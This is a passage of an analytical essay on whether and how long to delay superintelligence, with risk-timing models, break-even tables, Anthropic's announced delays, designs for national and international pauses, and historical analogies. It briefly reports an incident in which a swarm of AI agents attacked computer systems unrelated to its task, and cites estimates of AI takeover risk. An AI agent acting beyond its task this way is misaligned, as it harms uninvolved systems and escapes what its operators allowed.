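McAleese uses Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a natural existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.0001 percentage points a year. He guesses that a year of safety work would remove one percentage point of risk, 10,000 times as much. Human-made dangers are more serious. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.03 points a year on average. This is still far below one point, but it would cancel a third of the benefit if safety work removed only 0.1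 points a year.

New technologies could bring step risks of their own. McAleese names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which means making materials and machines atom by atom. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might make these technologies safe before anyone could misuse them. If these technologies came first, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then survive the launch of superintelligence as well. This argument applies only if the other technology arrives during the delay, so it matters much more for a delay of 50 years than for one of two, and less if slowing AI also slows the other technology.

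McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. Earlier in his report, he compares yearly changes in risk, which is a better guide. A 50% risk from AI is no reason to wait if a year of work would barely reduce it, while a 5% risk may be a reason to wait if a year of work would halve it.

Bostrom also mentions things that could change the rate of safety progress. A war during the delay could make AI more dangerous, while better human thinking could make it safer. He says Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a team of genetically engineered geniuses will eventually guide the world through the transition. If that worked, the most useful years of a delay might come decades after it began, long after the best launch date in Bostrom's models and after many people now alive had died.

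### Whether moving faster is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually want technology to advance faster. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity must pass through a dangerous range of technology before it reaches a safe one, moving faster means spending less time in danger. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is 18% if the dangerous period lasts 20 years and just under 10% if it lasts ten.

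In their notation, A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level. Humanity survives with probability e^(−X), where X is the total risk over time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator of the second integral, so doubling the speed halves the risk from each range of technology. Faster progress may make next year more dangerous, but humanity would have had to face those dangers eventually. Stopping for ever is the worst choice in this model, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain in the end. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

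The simple model gives no reason to expect technology to become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a society that can spend on safety. At any given level of caution, more advanced technology is more dangerous. But as in Jones's models, people value safety more as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for it. The yearly risk can then rise for a while and later fall towards zero. Faster growth brings the safer years forward, and the prospect of a richer future also makes people more careful today.

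This argument assumes that everything that affects the risk speeds up together, and that the risk doesn't come from advancing itself. These assumptions may not hold for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the first can fail, using an example in which technology keeps getting more dangerous while safety measures improve with time, however fast technology moves. The yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk X is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up so that A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

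The second condition fails if most of the danger lies in launching superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risky experiments that each have a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. If policy doesn't change, running such an experiment sooner doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe, since people face it once either way. A timing comparison assumes that a later launch would be safer, which would mean that launching sooner raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response widens the range of cases in which faster progress reduces the risk from such experiments, but faster progress could still raise or lower that risk overall.

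Their argument is stronger against a pause that leaves the world with dangerous but limited AI. If such systems added one percentage point of catastrophe risk each year, a pause at that stage would have to cut the launch risk by more than one point a year to reduce the total risk. But Bostrom also expects safety progress to be fastest at that stage. In the example with stages, the first 15 months of the pause would still remove 28 points of launch risk, while the limited systems would add a little over one. Each later year would remove about one point and add one, leaving the total risk almost unchanged.

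## Delays by one company, one country or everyone

In the models so far, a single planner picks the launch date for the whole world. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has that much control. A company, a government or a group of governments may decide to slow down while others carry on. The effect then depends on how much the decision changes when someone builds superintelligence, and on who builds it.

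### When only one developer waits

Suppose the leading company would launch today at a 20% risk of catastrophe. It is four months ahead of a rival that would launch at a 30% risk, and its safety work removes a tenth of its remaining risk each year. If it waits just under four months, it still launches first, and its risk falls by about 0.7 percentage points to 19.3%. For people now alive who value every year of life equally, a four-month delay needs to remove only about 0.2 points to be worthwhile.

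If the leader waits two years instead, the rival launches after four months. AI's benefits then arrive four months late, not two years, so people lose much less from the delay than it seems. But the risk at launch is 30%, and the leader's safety work in the other 20 months comes too late to affect it.

Companies rarely know exactly how far ahead they are. In this example, the four-month wait does more harm than good if the chance of the rival overtaking the leader in that time is more than about 5%. This is because losing the lead adds over ten percentage points of risk, while four months of safety work removes less than one if the leader stays ahead. If the rival is just as careful, losing the lead hurts the leader's business but makes little difference to anyone else. The argument against slowing down alone therefore depends on rivals being more dangerous than the leader, and every company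 has a motive to believe that about its competitors.

The 1,386 employees who have so far signed *Pacing the Frontier* want tools that could slow everyone down, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He feels strongly about delayed cures. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he treats these hopes as a reason to build AI carefully, and expects progress to "still seem fast" under the limits he proposes.

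Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, though the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

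He thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could "greatly reduce the risk".

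This is a timing comparison, though Amodei does not call it one. If the catastrophe risk is about 20%, a delay of one or two years is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers that risk by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If they discount the future and expect life after AI to be twice as good, the delay has to lower the risk by 1.5 to 3 points. Reducing it from 20% to 15% would be enough in either case. So if Amodei is right about what the time could achieve, even someone who cares as much as he does about delayed cures should accept the delay.

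### The cosmic dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold back a system that looks dangerous. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He therefore thinks people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

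This is a good objection to calculations that treat the risk as fixed, such as Jones's second model, but not to models in which safety work lowers it. Amodei's critics disagree with him about how low the risk can get and how long that takes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Greenblatt, also much less hopeful than Amodei, estimates that a 7% risk of AI takeover would remain after about ten years of internationally agreed delay.

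Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. (He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.) AI's benefits and the belief that it can be built safely are reasons not to give it up for ever, but only the concern about authoritarian states is a reason not to pause. That concern has much less force if those states pause too.

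### Anthropic's two delays

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's account of the first measure. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

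In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the second measure. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei would like a law requiring all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

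Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how quickly AI could automate its own development. The group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can make up much of the lost time.

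The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For these longer estimates, the group made the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of them are medians with wide uncertainty.

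The table shows how much risk each measure would have to remove to make up for the harm it would do to people now alive. It uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and a population of 8.2 billion.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Deaths in that time | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day wait | 2–4 weeks | 2.4–4.8 million | 0.03–0.06 points |
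| 60-to-90-day wait | 2–5 months | 10–26 million | 0.13–0.32 points |

For the training delay, 0.006 percentage points is about one in 16,000. The calculation counts each death equally, whether from ordinary causes or from a catastrophe that kills everyone. It also assumes that AI would end all deaths on arrival and that the benefits would be delayed by as many days as the dangerous capabilities. If the measure instead held back medical AI for the full six weeks, about 7 million people would die in that time and the break-even reduction would be 0.09 percentage points.

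Allowing for a 20% chance that the launch fails, and for the days of ordinary life that people gain by waiting, lowers the figure in the first row to about 0.003 to 0.004 points. For people who discount the future at 3% and expect life after AI to be twice as good, the figure is about 0.008 to 0.012 points. Neither estimate includes the chance that a less careful company takes the lead, which could easily matter more than the deaths. If a rival's launch carried ten more points of risk, a one in 1,000 chance of handing it the lead would add 0.01 points.

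The training delay may not remove even this much risk. If safety work removes one percentage point of risk a year, as McAleese guesses, two or three extra days would remove 0.005 to 0.008 points, which is barely enough. But Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to Roger Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's post. Better security could also protect the lead that gives a careful company time to wait, since anyone who stole the weights would catch up immediately.

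Delaying alone hurts Anthropic much more than it hurts patients. A company that falls six weeks behind may lose customers and revenue, even if the world gets its cures only three days later. Companies are therefore likely to delay less than would be best for everyone, which is a reason for governments to impose delays on all companies at once.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the measure has almost no drawbacks or benefits. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would help to settle such questions.

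### Too small a delay

Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will appear before the company can no longer stop its AI from taking control, though he thinks six may be a gross overestimate. If each wait stopped all progress, six waits of 14 days would delay that moment by 84 days. Lifland's figures of two and four weeks are lower still.

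He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer speed for the plan, and says the driver has to stop.

The break-even figures don't answer this criticism, because a three-day delay can do more good than harm and still leave nearly all of the danger in place. If the risk is 20% and a few days of work lower it by 0.008 percentage points, it is still about 20%. Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic compares its plan with going at full speed, when it could also give up building superintelligence. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do.

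He therefore supports a proposal called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. Dearnaley makes the opposite argument. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first, but only 60% if another company does. Then Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone.

Dearnaley's 20-point gap overstates the loss, because Anthropic might not win the race if it stayed in. If it has a one in three chance of being first, staying gives the world a 67% chance of a good outcome and leaving gives 60%. If leaving could also shock governments into a coordinated slowdown with a 90% chance of a good outcome, it would be the better choice if the chance of such a slowdown were above about 22%. Neither side has good evidence about that chance, which matters more here than the number of deaths during the delay.

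A company that stays in the race also speeds it up. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful company's safety practices spread because job candidates and customers prefer them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example pulls others towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. If Anthropic's departure slowed the field enough to raise the other companies' chance of success from 60% to 67%, staying would have no advantage.

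There is some evidence that rivals follow. Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing with Amodei that pacing is needed and promising to admit independent evaluators too. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

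### When one country slows down

A government can make all its companies slow down together, so none of them loses ground to the others. The country's lead over foreign developers then limits how long they can wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using up a full year's lead would cut it to 18%. That two-point drop is about four times what people now alive need for the delay to benefit them, if they value every year of life equally. If the delay lasts longer than the lead, a foreign developer could get ahead, which is again a problem if that developer is less careful.

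The US lead over China can change. Amodei wants to keep limits on exports of AI chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's main plan puts an international agreement first.

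Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The early pause would give up some of the American lead, but it could also make a longer delay possible. Amodei disagrees with this plan partly over how many years safety will take. A national lead might provide much of the time needed if safety takes one or two years, but it can't if safety takes ten.

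### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways a pause could come about.

| Kind of pause | What limits its length | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Very little time if the race is close |
| A government moratorium | Politics at home and competition abroad | Bureaucracy, military AI projects, abuse of power |
| An international ban | How long countries keep to it | Cheating, conflict over cheating, a powerful system of enforcement |

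He finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear by then, the competitor may agree to wait too. But he says that nobody knows who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

A government moratorium can last longer. But if it exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the armed forces, which would be less open, focus more on weapons and perhaps do less skilled safety work. Leaders could also use military AI to seize more power. A rule that allowed AI once it met a safety standard might be better than a ban, but Bostrom doubts that lawmakers could define the standard precisely enough.

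An international ban could also cover military projects. Without strict enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Strict enforcement would make the ban harder to end, and the inspectors' powers might themselves become dangerous. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could safely pause alone, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

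### Side effects and replies

Bostrom says that even a failed campaign for a pause could do harm. If no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. Supporters of AI may unite and sideline safety researchers, some campaigners may turn to violence, and rival governments may conclude that AI is too important to lose. An actual pause could bring rules that add paperwork without reducing risk, or a recession that makes countries more hostile to one another. He adds that a failed campaign might also do some good, such as making governments more willing to fund safety research.

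People who favour a coordinated halt reply that many of these are ways a pause could fail, and so are reasons to design it well. If there are secret projects, military exemptions or cheating, AI development has not really stopped. This is true, but a government can only attempt a pause and cannot guarantee that it will succeed. Suppose a successful halt would lower the risk from 20% to 12% and a failed attempt would raise it to 23%. Ignoring any harm from the delay itself, the attempt lowers the risk on average only if its chance of success is above 27%.

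They also reply that the world controls nuclear materials and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and they think large data centres are currently no harder to control. They add that the economy prospered before advanced AI and doesn't depend on it, and that campaigners aren't solely to blame if companies and officials play down the danger, because some already do. A pause in 2023 might have been too early, but they think one in 2026 would not be.

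The comparison with weapons works best while dangerous AI still needs huge data centres. The economic reply is weaker, because stopping an investment boom can cause a recession even if people lived well before the boom began. Some supporters of an international agreement accept that it would hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule. But they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

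## When a delay becomes a permanent loss

The objection to the now-or-never comparison assumes that slowing AI down only postpones its benefits. Nobody can guarantee this in advance. A pause that people expect to last two years might never end, and even a small chance of giving up AI permanently can change the answer.

### How large a chance is too large

Let q be the probability that a pause never ends. In the running example, launching now is worth 80, waiting two years is worth 83.3 and never building AI is worth 5. Waiting is then worth 83.3 with probability 1 − q and 5 with probability q, so it is better than launching now only if

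q < (83.3 − 80) / (83.3 − 5) = 3.3 / 78.3 ≈ 4.2%.

The 78.3 in this formula is the total benefit of AI, reduced by the two-year delay and the remaining risk. The comparison includes it again, multiplied by q, because people might now lose all of it. If q is 5%, the expected loss is 3.9, which is more than the 3.3 that people gain from a safer launch.

A pause that removes more risk can be worthwhile even with a larger chance of becoming permanent. In the table, the catastrophe risk is 20% today and the pause is meant to last two years.

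| Risk after the pause | Value of waiting if the pause ends | Highest acceptable chance that it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 80.4 | 0.5% |
| 15% | 83.3 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 88.2 | 9.9% |
| 5% | 93.1 | 14.9% |
| 0% | 98 | 19.4% |

Even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would not be worthwhile if it had more than a 19% chance of never ending. In this example, a world that never gets AI is almost as badly off as one that AI destroys, so people gain little by exchanging a 20% chance of destruction for a 20% chance of never getting AI. They can accept a higher chance that the pause never ends when AI is more dangerous. If the risk today were 50% and two years of work removed a quarter of it, as in the original example, the limit would be 20%.

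As before, raising the value of success hardly changes the answer. If success were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the limit would fall only from 4.2% to 4.0%. The quality of life without AI matters more. Someone who values an ordinary human future at 50, half as much as a future with successful AI, can accept a q of up to 9.9%. Someone who values it at 80 or more has no reason to launch now at a 20% risk, however likely the pause is to become permanent.

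### Pauses that overrun

A pause can last much longer than planned without being permanent. Suppose the two-year pause in the example lasts 20 years, and each two years of delay reduces the prize by another 2%. If safety work keeps removing a quarter of the remaining risk every two years, launching after 20 years is worth 80.8, slightly more than launching today. If safety work stalls after the first two years, it is worth 69.5. Both results are far better than the 5 from never having AI, so most of the harm from a badly run pause comes from the chance that it never ends.

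For people now alive, a pause counts as permanent if it outlasts their lives, so q is the probability that it will. A century-long pause would outlast almost all of them. For someone who cares mainly about the very long future, a century is a short wait, and q is only the probability that humanity never builds AI. Two people can therefore agree about how long a pause is likely to last and still use different values of q.

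### How a pause could harden into a ban

Bostrom worries that governments might introduce a moratorium as a short break for safety work, then let it become a ban in practice or keep extending it. He suggests this could happen even if everyone wants AI eventually, because people often care far more about the next few moments than about anything later. A swimmer who has decided to go in may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, and an ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain that hesitation. When the launch date for AI arrives, people may similarly decide "not today", and decide the same thing on the next date.

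A rough calculation suggests how strong this reluctance would have to be. Suppose that launching carries a 5% risk, that further work can't reduce it, and that AI would make life longer but no better. The risk will be the same tomorrow, so waiting a day only guarantees people one more ordinary day, and it adds a tiny chance that they die before the launch. With today's death rate and a 3% discount rate, people would put off the launch every day if they gave everything after today less than about a quarter of its usual weight. If they otherwise valued all years equally, that weight would have to be below 1%. The mechanism is therefore possible, but only if people care very little about anything after today.

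Bostrom's second mechanism could postpone the launch endlessly even if everyone is consistent. The people who control the launch may always be fairly young and healthy, and may reasonably prefer to wait for decades. After those decades, other fairly young and healthy people will be in charge, with their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement by either mechanism, but he worries more about it if a single developer is dominant or an international body has wide discretion over the date.

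Bostrom also expects a moratorium to be easier to lift if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI, because such a movement might make the idea of superintelligence disreputable. Officials who later thought AI was safe enough would then have to defend something that voters had come to see as shameful.

The condition for ending a pause could also be impossible to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that would end once development can proceed without risks such as human extinction and misuse. If that means no risk at all, the halt may never end, since even in Bostrom's basic model the risk keeps falling but never reaches zero.

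Somebody also has to decide when the condition is met. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates "red-lighting", which means stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that green-lighting is harder to organise between countries. To judge whether a new system is safe, an international body might need to see algorithms and other secrets that countries would be unwilling to share. Governments could therefore agree on how to stop long before they agree on how to start again. This seems more likely than procrastination to cause a very long pause, because it would need only an unresolved disagreement.

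### Whether the money would come back

A different worry is that nobody could resume AI development after governments lifted a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only two basic forces push AI forward, Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to improve) and the growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets, and investors are easily frightened. They would be hard to win back, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that now may be the best chance to build it.

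A long pause would probably frighten investors away, but that is a better argument for expecting a slow restart than for expecting no restart. Greenblatt estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about a thousandfold since 2020. If spending stayed constant and chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, the next thousandfold increase would take 20 years instead of about six. Most people alive today would still be alive then. AI research has also recovered from two earlier funding slumps, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

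Better algorithms are missing from wolajacy's two forces. They let developers do more with the same chips, and researchers could keep finding them with much less money. After a pause, investors would also know that large AI models work and that people will pay for them, which they did not know in the earlier slumps.

A 20-year winter would still be a serious loss. In the running example, waiting would then be worth between 69.5 and 80.8, depending on whether safety work continued, compared with 80 for launching now. Safety researchers get much of their funding from the same companies, so the lower figure may be more realistic. If every pause led to a winter of that length, someone who accepted the example's figures would have little reason to support a pause, even with no chance of permanent relinquishment. wolajacy's case is therefore strongest as a claim that the delay would be much longer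 than anyone intended.

### Why a permanent halt is hard to keep

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks instead that there is little risk of a halt in AI development lasting an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to a man on fire not wanting anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She also thinks it shows an odd distrust of the future, as if people today were so much more capable of acting than their successors that they should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for themselves.

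Her last point implies that q should include only halts that continue by mistake. If people in 2060 know much more about AI and decide not to build it, they may be right. In the running example, never building AI is better than launching it at any risk above 95%, so a pause that revealed such a risk should become permanent. Grace's analogy is weaker for mistaken halts, because a man who is cold can light another fire, while governments that wanted to restart AI might first have to dismantle a treaty, an inspectorate and a body of law, with many people opposed.

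Grace also holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will very often just slow things down by accident. In the running example, a catastrophe loses 100 units, 50 times as much as a needless two-year delay to a successful launch. This supports her claim if the delay ends, but a permanent halt loses 95 units. Her claim about the stakes therefore depends on her claim that a permanent halt is unlikely, unless she also thinks an ordinary human future would be nearly as good as one with AI.

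Competition is another reason to expect a low q. A halt would be permanent only if every country capable of building advanced AI kept to it, even when losing a war or falling behind its neighbours. Carlsmith adds that as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the controls can produce more capable AI. He thinks this could greatly limit how long a halt lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

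But a pause that ends because someone cheats is not the pause that its supporters wanted. Suppose the two-year pause in the example ends with a careless developer launching at a 30% risk. The result is worth 68.6, compared with 83.3 if the pause ends as planned and 80 if the leading developer launches today. If there were no chance of permanence, the pause would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of such a collapse was below about 22%. With both dangers present, waiting is better when

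78.3 × (chance of permanence) + 14.7 × (chance of collapse) < 3.3.

A given chance of permanence is thus about five times as harmful as the same chance of collapse. Stricter enforcement makes collapse less likely but permanence more likely, so to be worthwhile, it has to lower the chance of collapse by more than about five percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of permanence. A weak agreement can therefore be better than a strong one, but only if its weakness doesn't mainly benefit the most careless developers.

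### Nuclear power

Fear, regulation and rising costs can slow the spread of a useful technology, as they did with nuclear power. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009, mainly by replacing coal. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) estimated that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more if costs had kept falling and construction had kept accelerating as they did before the 1970s.

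If both figures are right, the world lost about five times as many lives to the slowdown as nuclear power saved. But the 9.5 million is an upper estimate. It extends an early trend for decades, and that trend ended partly because of opposition and partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made large plants expensive.

These deaths are a permanent loss, but engineers can still build reactors, and future generations can still have the cheap, clean electricity. In the timing comparison, avoiding these deaths would have been part of the value of getting nuclear power sooner, while the world as a whole was never at risk of losing the total benefit.

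Individual countries came closer to losing nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the country closed its last reactors in 1990, and voters rejected a return in 2011. Swedes voted in 1980 for a plan to close their reactors by 2010, but in 2010 Sweden's parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones. France, meanwhile, went from getting almost none of its electricity from nuclear power to getting about three-quarters in under 20 years. A national ban can therefore last for decades without stopping other countries from using the technology.

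The American experience with nuclear power supports wolajacy's point about momentum. After the late 1970s, U.S. companies began no new reactors for more than 30 years. When they resumed, the two reactors they completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original budget. Suppliers and skilled workers had moved to other work, which made restarting harder but not impossible.

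### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a closer analogy to a medical benefit of AI. Scientists modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and published their results in 2000. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

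Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that India alone had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life to about a decade of delay. Children who died or went blind in that time will not benefit if India approves Golden Rice next year. Some of the delay was not the fault of opponents or regulators. The first version of the rice contained too little beta-carotene to be very useful, a much richer one followed in 2005, and breeders then needed years to get the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow.

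Part of the rice's total benefit has also disappeared, without any ban, because vitamin A capsules and better diets have reached many of the children it would have helped. Medical progress during a long AI pause could likewise reduce AI's total benefit, though patients cured this way would have lost nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Neither technology gave a country much power over its rivals, and governments could replace reactors with coal plants and Golden Rice with vitamin A capsules. Advanced AI could give a country a decisive military and economic advantage, so the pressure to resume development would be much greater. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel in this respect, and most countries that have them have kept them despite decades of opposition.

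The dangers also differ. Even the worst nuclear accident could not have killed everyone, and no serious evidence suggested that Golden Rice would kill anyone. Delaying either technology could remove little risk, so the losses were large compared with the gain in safety. An AI pause with the same death toll could be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by several percentage points.

These cases also can't be used to estimate q, because people remember them for their excessive caution. Moratoriums that ended on time attract less attention. In 1974, for example, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and the research went ahead. A fair sample would include moratoriums like this one, as well as technologies that people rightly stopped.

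Together, the cases suggest that delays of several decades are common in single countries, but that permanent, worldwide halts made by mistake are much rarer. That is reassuring for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, but less so for a 60-year-old, because the gap in American reactor construction lasted longer than their remaining life expectancy.

### Pauses that end by default

How likely a delay is to become permanent also depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable systems, tries to persuade others to do the same, and resumes if they don't. Meanwhile, it moves its researchers to alignment and to improving its products instead of dismissing them. This answers part of the worry about momentum, since the company keeps its staff and can still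 earn money from existing models.

He concedes that such a promise is awkward to make. The company would have to decide whether its pause had influenced anyone, and the evidence would be ambiguous and depend on guesses about rivals' strategies. Companies don't usually act on evidence like that. Still, if the company misjudges, it will probably resume too early, because a company that is falling behind its competitors has a strong incentive to conclude that its pause has failed.

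Governments could get a similar effect with an expiry date. Suppose a pause lasts two years and ends unless they renew it. If they have an even chance of renewing it each time, the chance that it lasts more than 20 years is below 0.1%. If they renew it nine times out of ten, that chance is 35%, but the chance that it lasts more than 50 years is only about 7%. Such a pause would become permanent only if renewal became almost automatic.

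A ban with no expiry date continues until enough governments agree to lift it, and a few determined opponents may be able to block them. Supporters of a pause who are confident that people will want AI later lose little by accepting an expiry date, as long as they can trust governments to renew the pause while the danger remains. Those who don't trust governments to do so have a reason to prefer an open-ended ban, but the ban must then remove enough risk to justify the higher chance that it never ends.

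## Whose interests count: people alive now, future people and AI successors

The best delay depends on whose interests count, and this choice can change the answer more than any other assumption in the models.

### When every future life counts

Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" makes the best-known case for patience, though it begins with a calculation that seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

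Extinction, however, would cost all the lives that could ever follow. The comparison takes four steps, if the future lasts a billion years:

1. Each century supports 10²³ lives, so a year's delay loses 10²¹.
2. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the whole future holds 10³⁰ lives.
3. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves 1% of these on average, or 10²⁸ lives.
4. 10²⁸ divided by 10²¹ is 10⁷, so one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

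Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for several billion years. The result depends only on the length of the future. The numbers of stars and people cancel out, as the size of the prize did in earlier comparisons. He concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed.

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, delaying AI by a year would be worthwhile on this view if it removed 0.00000008 percentage points of risk. For people now alive who value every year equally, a year's delay would have to remove 0.53 percentage points to break even.

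The result depends on the assumption that the future will be very long. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, with or without AI, it would last about 1,000 years on average, and reducing the extinction risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 12 years. A discount rate of 0.1% a year has the same effect. Justifying a delay of millions of years requires believing that civilisation will eventually become almost perfectly safe, and caring about its last century as much as this one.

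Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can achieve. Permanently giving up AI might qualify. If it does, a pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of never building AI by the same amount leaves total existential risk unchanged.

### Whether an earlier start has lasting value

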